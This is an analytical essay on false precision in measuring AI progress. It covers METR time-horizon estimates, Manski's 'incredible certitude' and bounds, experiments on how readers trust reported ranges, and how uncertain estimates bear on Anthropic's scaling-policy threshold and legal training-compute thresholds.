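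METR's figures changed twice in early 2026, with the new task suite in January and the correction in March. Manifold's question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows a new suite if it is a clear successor whose tasks are about as hard at each length. Costa compared METR's first two suites, and with the slope he found, a doubling time of 3.7 months on the old suite would become 3.1 months on the new one, which falls in a different answer range.

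If METR stops publishing, the same question, which is about 2026, could resolve almost entirely on progress in 2025. One trader calculated that if METR had reported nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the answer would have been 3.7 months, based on models released in the year before that one.

There was a real chance that METR would stop publishing time horizons. A comment on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* describes an informal poll in which METR staff gave, on average, only about a 60% chance that a question on the horizon at the end of 2026 would have a clear answer. Even when METR keeps publishing, it doesn't test every model. It warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and by August it had published no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone forecasting the longest reported horizon therefore also has to predict how much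 testing METR will do.

Forecasting questions that never get an answer can bias the record as well as shrink it. METR is most likely to become unable to measure time horizons when models improve faster than it can build harder tasks, which is also when forecasts are most likely to be too low. If questions about those horizons go unanswered, the record will make forecasters look less prone to underestimating AI than they are.

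Asking yes-or-no questions about a set of thresholds can reduce this problem, because part of the forecast can still be scored when the true value is above the range that can be measured. For example, METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview doesn't show whether the horizon is 16 to 24 hours or more than 24, which were separate options in the August question, but it is enough to score a question about whether the horizon passed 14 hours.

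## False precision and how to state uncertainty

A forecasting question can't be settled without a definite number, and a headline usually has room for only one. After METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, EconoTimes' headline, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), gave METR's central estimate but not its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The line underneath mentioned "substantial uncertainty" but not how much.

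The interval reported with an estimate may cover only part of the error. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for errors in each model's score, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Combining rough figures can also produce one that looks exact. Suppose the best time horizon was 16 hours on 8 May 2026 and doubles every 110 days, midway between METR's two recent estimates of 89 and 131 days. It would then reach a working month of 167 hours after 372 days, on 15 May 2027. A doubling time of 89 days would move that date to 5 March, and 131 days would move it to 25 July. METR also reported the starting horizon as "at least 16 hours", so this calculation can't reliably predict even the month.

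Agreement between charts can also mislead readers, who may count three charts that show the same trend as three independent pieces of evidence. Charts of 50% horizons, 80% horizons and doubling times may all use the same 228 METR tasks, so a fault in the tasks would affect all of them.

### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for conclusions that analysts state more firmly than their evidence allows. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) starts from the premise that data lead to a conclusion only when combined with assumptions. With the same data, stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility.

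Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers illustrates the trade-off. He started from an eightfold rise in merged code, which doesn't show how much faster research went. He then assumed that new lines were as good as old ones and applied standard economic models, all of which put the speed-up from coding agents above a factor of 2. Anyone who doubts that the new code is as good has less reason to accept that conclusion.

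Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws. In March 2010 it forecast that a health care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its letter gave no range for this figure, although the result depended on how patients, insurers and doctors would react. Its forecast for the decade after that was only a "broad range". Manski objects that uncertainty doesn't suddenly begin after ten years. He is confident that the office's director knew the figure was rough but felt bound by the custom of giving Congress a single number.

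Manski distinguishes six practices that produce incredible certitude. The examples from AI are not his.

| Practice | What happens | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People treat a widely accepted figure as true | Quoting a seven-month doubling time as a settled fact |
| Duelling certitudes | Analysts give contradictory figures, each without a range | One forecast assumes methods improve 3-fold a year, another 6-fold |
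| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions to reach a chosen conclusion | Starting a trend in whichever year gives the preferred date |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst extends a result using an untenable assumption | Applying a trend in software tasks to all office work |
| Illogical certitude | The conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence | Treating an interval that includes zero as proof of no effect |
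| Media overreach | Journalists report a result too early or exaggerate it | Reporting a gain on well-specified tasks as a gain in everything |

*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) describes how researchers who can't credibly answer the question that matters sometimes give a precise answer to a different one. AI benchmarks make this substitution easy. A score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified precisely measures the share of 500 repairs that passed their checks, but people often read it as a measure of how well a model programs.

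### Bounds

Manski instead proposes reporting bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data under assumptions weak enough to be credible. The analyst can then add stronger assumptions and show how much each one narrows the range.

Costa's audit, for example, had training compute estimates for 8 of 27 closed AI systems. Suppose 2 of those 8 (an invented number) used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and someone asks what share of all 27 did.

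| Assumption about the other 19 systems | Share of all 27 above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 7% to 78% |
| They exceed it at least as often as the 8 | 25% to 78% |
| They exceed it exactly as often as the 8 | 25% |

The lower bound of 7% counts only the 2 known cases, and the upper bound of 78% adds all 19 unknown ones. The single figure of 25% requires assuming that the unknown systems resemble the known ones, which is doubtful because companies choose what to disclose.

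Unlike a confidence interval, these bounds don't narrow as the sample grows. With 270 systems and the same rate of disclosure, they would still run from 7% to 78%. They narrow only when someone supplies the kind of information that's missing, even if only approximately. Kaplan's upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models would help, although he didn't say which models he meant.

Bounds can be too wide to satisfy the people who asked for an estimate. When Manski presented his early work on them in 1988, another economist, Jerry Hausman, told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Milton Friedman had earlier advised scientists to choose between equally well-supported hypotheses by criteria such as simplicity. Manski replies that Friedman never explained why scientists should choose only one when they could report what each predicts. Jonas Moss did this with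 his four growth curves for time horizons, and the dates for a one-month horizon ran from November 2027 to almost never.

### Other ways to avoid claiming too much

Analysts can report a range across different methods, as METR did with its range of 1.1 to 2.9. This shows readers how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. But someone has to decide which methods are reasonable, and one strange choice can make the range very wide. The truth can also lie outside the range if every method shares a mistake. In a document that Manski cites, US health officials warned that the real costs of the 2010 reform could fall outside the range of all the published estimates.

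If a test can't measure something, the tester can decline to give a point estimate. METR did this for Claude Mythos Preview, reporting only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. This prevents meaningless comparisons, but it leaves a gap in the record for the most capable models, which interest people most. Others may fill that gap with less reliable figures, such as horizons converted from ECI scores.

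Separating measurement from judgement helps readers see which kind of claim they are relying on. METR reported its measured speed-up of 1.9 separately from its team's overall judgement of about 2. Kwa labelled his assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion, noted that others at METR disagreed, and disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had. Such labels take little effort to write, but people who repeat the number often leave them out. Some readers may also give a judgement too little weight because nobody calculated it, even if it draws on more evidence than the measurement does.

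Using several measures helps most when they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Agreement between a benchmark, a randomised trial and a company's records of delegated work would be stronger evidence than agreement between three benchmarks. That evidence would also cost much more to collect, and the trial's results might be for models that are a year old.

Version numbers help readers tell a change in the models from a change in the test. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimated pace of progress rose considerably. Readers who know which version produced each figure can ask how much of that change came from the new tasks, but to find out, the tester has to run old models on the new version, which takes time and money.

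Finally, analysts can commit to a forecast or a method before they see the results. Readers could grade Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon because it named a measure, a date and a range. Committing to a method also stops an analyst from trying several and publishing only the most striking result. But the plan can go out of date. METR changed its task suite the same month Cotra published her forecast.

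### How readers respond to ranges

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a trial on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In one of four experiments, people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Other groups saw the figure with either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.75 standard deviations, while the range reduced it by 0.17, which could have been chance. Across all four experiments, the average reductions were 0.55 for the sentence and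 0.15 for the range. The pattern was similar for migration statistics, a contested subject, regardless of people's views on immigration.

Putting "estimated" or "around" before a number didn't make readers see it as less certain. In the experiment that compared the most formats, printing a range next to the central figure left trust almost unchanged, but a range on its own or a figure with "±" reduced it by about a third of a standard deviation. On this evidence, "1.9 (1.5 to 2.8)" is a good way to report METR's estimate.

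On the BBC website, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, while others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain, but it had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Van der Bles and colleagues found that readers noticed the range but paid little attention to its width. Halving or doubling it hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the figure was. An analyst therefore needs to explain what the range means. For METR's estimate, the analyst could write that progress may be anywhere from one and a half to nearly three times as fast as before, which includes values above and below Anthropic's threshold.

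These experiments measured trust, not the quality of decisions, and they used statistics about the past and present, so the results may not hold for forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Some loss of trust is reasonable if readers had never considered that the figure might be wrong.

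Vague wording also doesn't help anyone compare options. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski complained that people had widely recognised the uncertainties about the disease but hadn't measured them well enough to support good decisions.

### Is 1.9 above or below 2?

Some decisions depend on whether a number is above or below a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI progress that is twice as fast as before because of AI. METR's estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values on both sides of 2. METR and the policy use different baselines, but even if the baselines were the same, the estimate would not show whether the threshold had been crossed.

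To estimate the chance that the true value exceeds 2, suppose that the error is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error of the logarithm is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(2.8/1.5)}{3.92} \approx 0.159$$

If the curve is centred on $c$, the chance of exceeding 2 is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 2 - \ln c}{\sigma}\right)$$

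where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With $c$ at 1.9, the chance is about 37%. But 1.9 isn't in the middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale. The geometric midpoint is $\sqrt{1.5 \times 2.8}$, or 2.05, and centring the curve there gives about 56%. Both calculations treat the interval as a range of probable values, which a confidence interval doesn't strictly provide.

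The table adds three of METR's other central estimates and uses the same standard error for all of them.

| Centre of the curve | Where it comes from | Chance that the speed-up exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative estimate | under 0.1% |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1% |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 37% |
| 2.05 | Geometric midpoint of the interval | 56% |
| 2.9 | METR's highest alternative estimate | 99% |

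The data don't show whether the true speed-up is above or below 2, and more testing probably won't resolve this soon. Even if the true value were 1.9, showing with 95% confidence that it was below 2 would require a standard error about a fifth as large, and so about 26 times as much independent data. The estimate has also changed by more than the 0.1 gap between it and 2. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's documents had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, and later at about 1.7.

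A rule can still give a clear answer if it specifies in advance which side uncertainty counts against. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) faces a similar problem when officials want to hear simply that something is safe or unsafe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* proposes first defining how much certainty "safe" requires. Scientists can then give an unqualified answer.

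Anthropic's threshold could work in the same way:

- **Crossed unless the company is 90% sure it hasn't been:** the threshold counts as crossed at either 37% or 56%.
- **Crossed only if the company is 90% sure it has been:** the threshold counts as not crossed at either figure.
- **Crossed if that is more likely than not:** the answer is no at 37% and yes at 56%.

The answer from the "more likely than not" rule depends here on where the analyst centres a curve, although the rule seems the most neutral. A company or regulator could instead choose a rule by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. If a false alarm does harm $F$ and a missed crossing does harm $M$, acting has the lower expected harm when the probability of a crossing is above $F/(F+M)$. If a missed crossing is five times as harmful, that level is one sixth, about 17%, so the company should act at either 37% or 56%.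 The rule also has to specify the method of analysis, because a central estimate of 1.4 would put the probability at only 1%.

Anthropic (2026) clarified its policy's threshold in April after readers found the wording about a doubled rate of progress unclear. By July, according to Cotra, the policy counted the threshold as met if the company either observed that rate or expected it. She read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

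According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Because the policy counted expectations, Anthropic could decide without knowing whether the current speed-up was 1.9 or 2.1.

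### Legal thresholds for training compute

Lawmakers have drawn similar lines for training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares two of them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required developers to report their plans, security measures and test results for models above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

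Claiming to know which side of a threshold a model is on without enough evidence is false precision. Setting an exact threshold isn't false precision in itself. A speed limit is useful even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous one mile an hour above it.

Suppose an outsider estimates that a model took $5.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2.3 either way. If the error is lognormal, the chance that the model exceeded the EU threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP is about 98%, but the chance that it exceeded the American threshold of $10^{26}$ is about 23%. The estimate is good enough for the EU threshold but leaves real doubt about the American one. If a mistake about the hardware also doubled the estimate, the correct chances would be about 88% and 6%.

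Developers know their own training compute much better than outsiders do, but whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on what counts as training compute. Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring it and recommended counting only pretraining. According to Epoch AI, the EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training text, which the US order did not. Suppose pretraining takes $8.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and generating the text takes a quarter as much, the proportion for Microsoft's phi-4. The total of $1.06 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is above the EU's threshold, although pretraining alone is below it.

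Heim and Koessler argued that the exact method of measurement isn't critical, because pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 2.3-fold error equals about seven months of growth, so a leading developer would soon pass the threshold under any method. That argument looks weaker since Kaplan disclosed that some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 were still below $10^{26}$ FLOP. Models may stay close to a threshold for longer than Heim and Koessler expected.

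Even an exact count of training compute would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA-Diamond and o1-high scored 77%, although the reasoning training probably added less than 10% to the compute. A legal threshold based on compute would treat the two models almost identically.

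Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute only as an initial filter to decide which models need closer examination. Tests of those models would then help determine what safeguards they need. This makes errors in the compute estimate less harmful, because a model flagged unnecessarily faces extra reporting and tests rather than a ban. If missing a dangerous model would be much worse than flagging a safe one, a regulator could also require notification from any developer whose best estimate is at least half the threshold. This would put the burden of measurement uncertainty on developers rather than the public.

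### When a range seems too wide to use

One objection to publishing wide ranges is that readers can keep believing whatever they already believed. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the pace had already doubled. Both estimates fall within METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers will find it harder to use the range to protect a prior belief if each part of it is stated with its assumptions. METR got 1.4 by including models from all developers, so someone who prefers 1.4 to 1.9 has to explain why including them all makes a better comparison, and others can challenge that explanation.

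Another objection is that uncertainty leads to inaction, because a wide range can make waiting seem like the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

But even a wide range can rule out some options. Suppose a government reviews its AI rules every 12 months because it wants no more than a year's progress, at the old pace, between reviews. METR's team considered it unsurprising if progress at Anthropic were now 1.3 to 3 times as fast. That much progress would then take between about nine months and four, so annual reviews would be too infrequent anywhere in the range. The range doesn't show whether to hold reviews every nine months or every four, but the government could start with every six and adjust as better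 evidence arrives.

Manski considers the practical arguments that giving a single number simplifies decisions and helps people coordinate. He accepts that these may justify false certainty in a few situations, but not as a general practice, because people who believe the number may make worse decisions and see no need for further research. A government that took 1.9 as exact would schedule reviews about every six months too, but it would have no reason to pay for better measurements or plan for a pace of 3.
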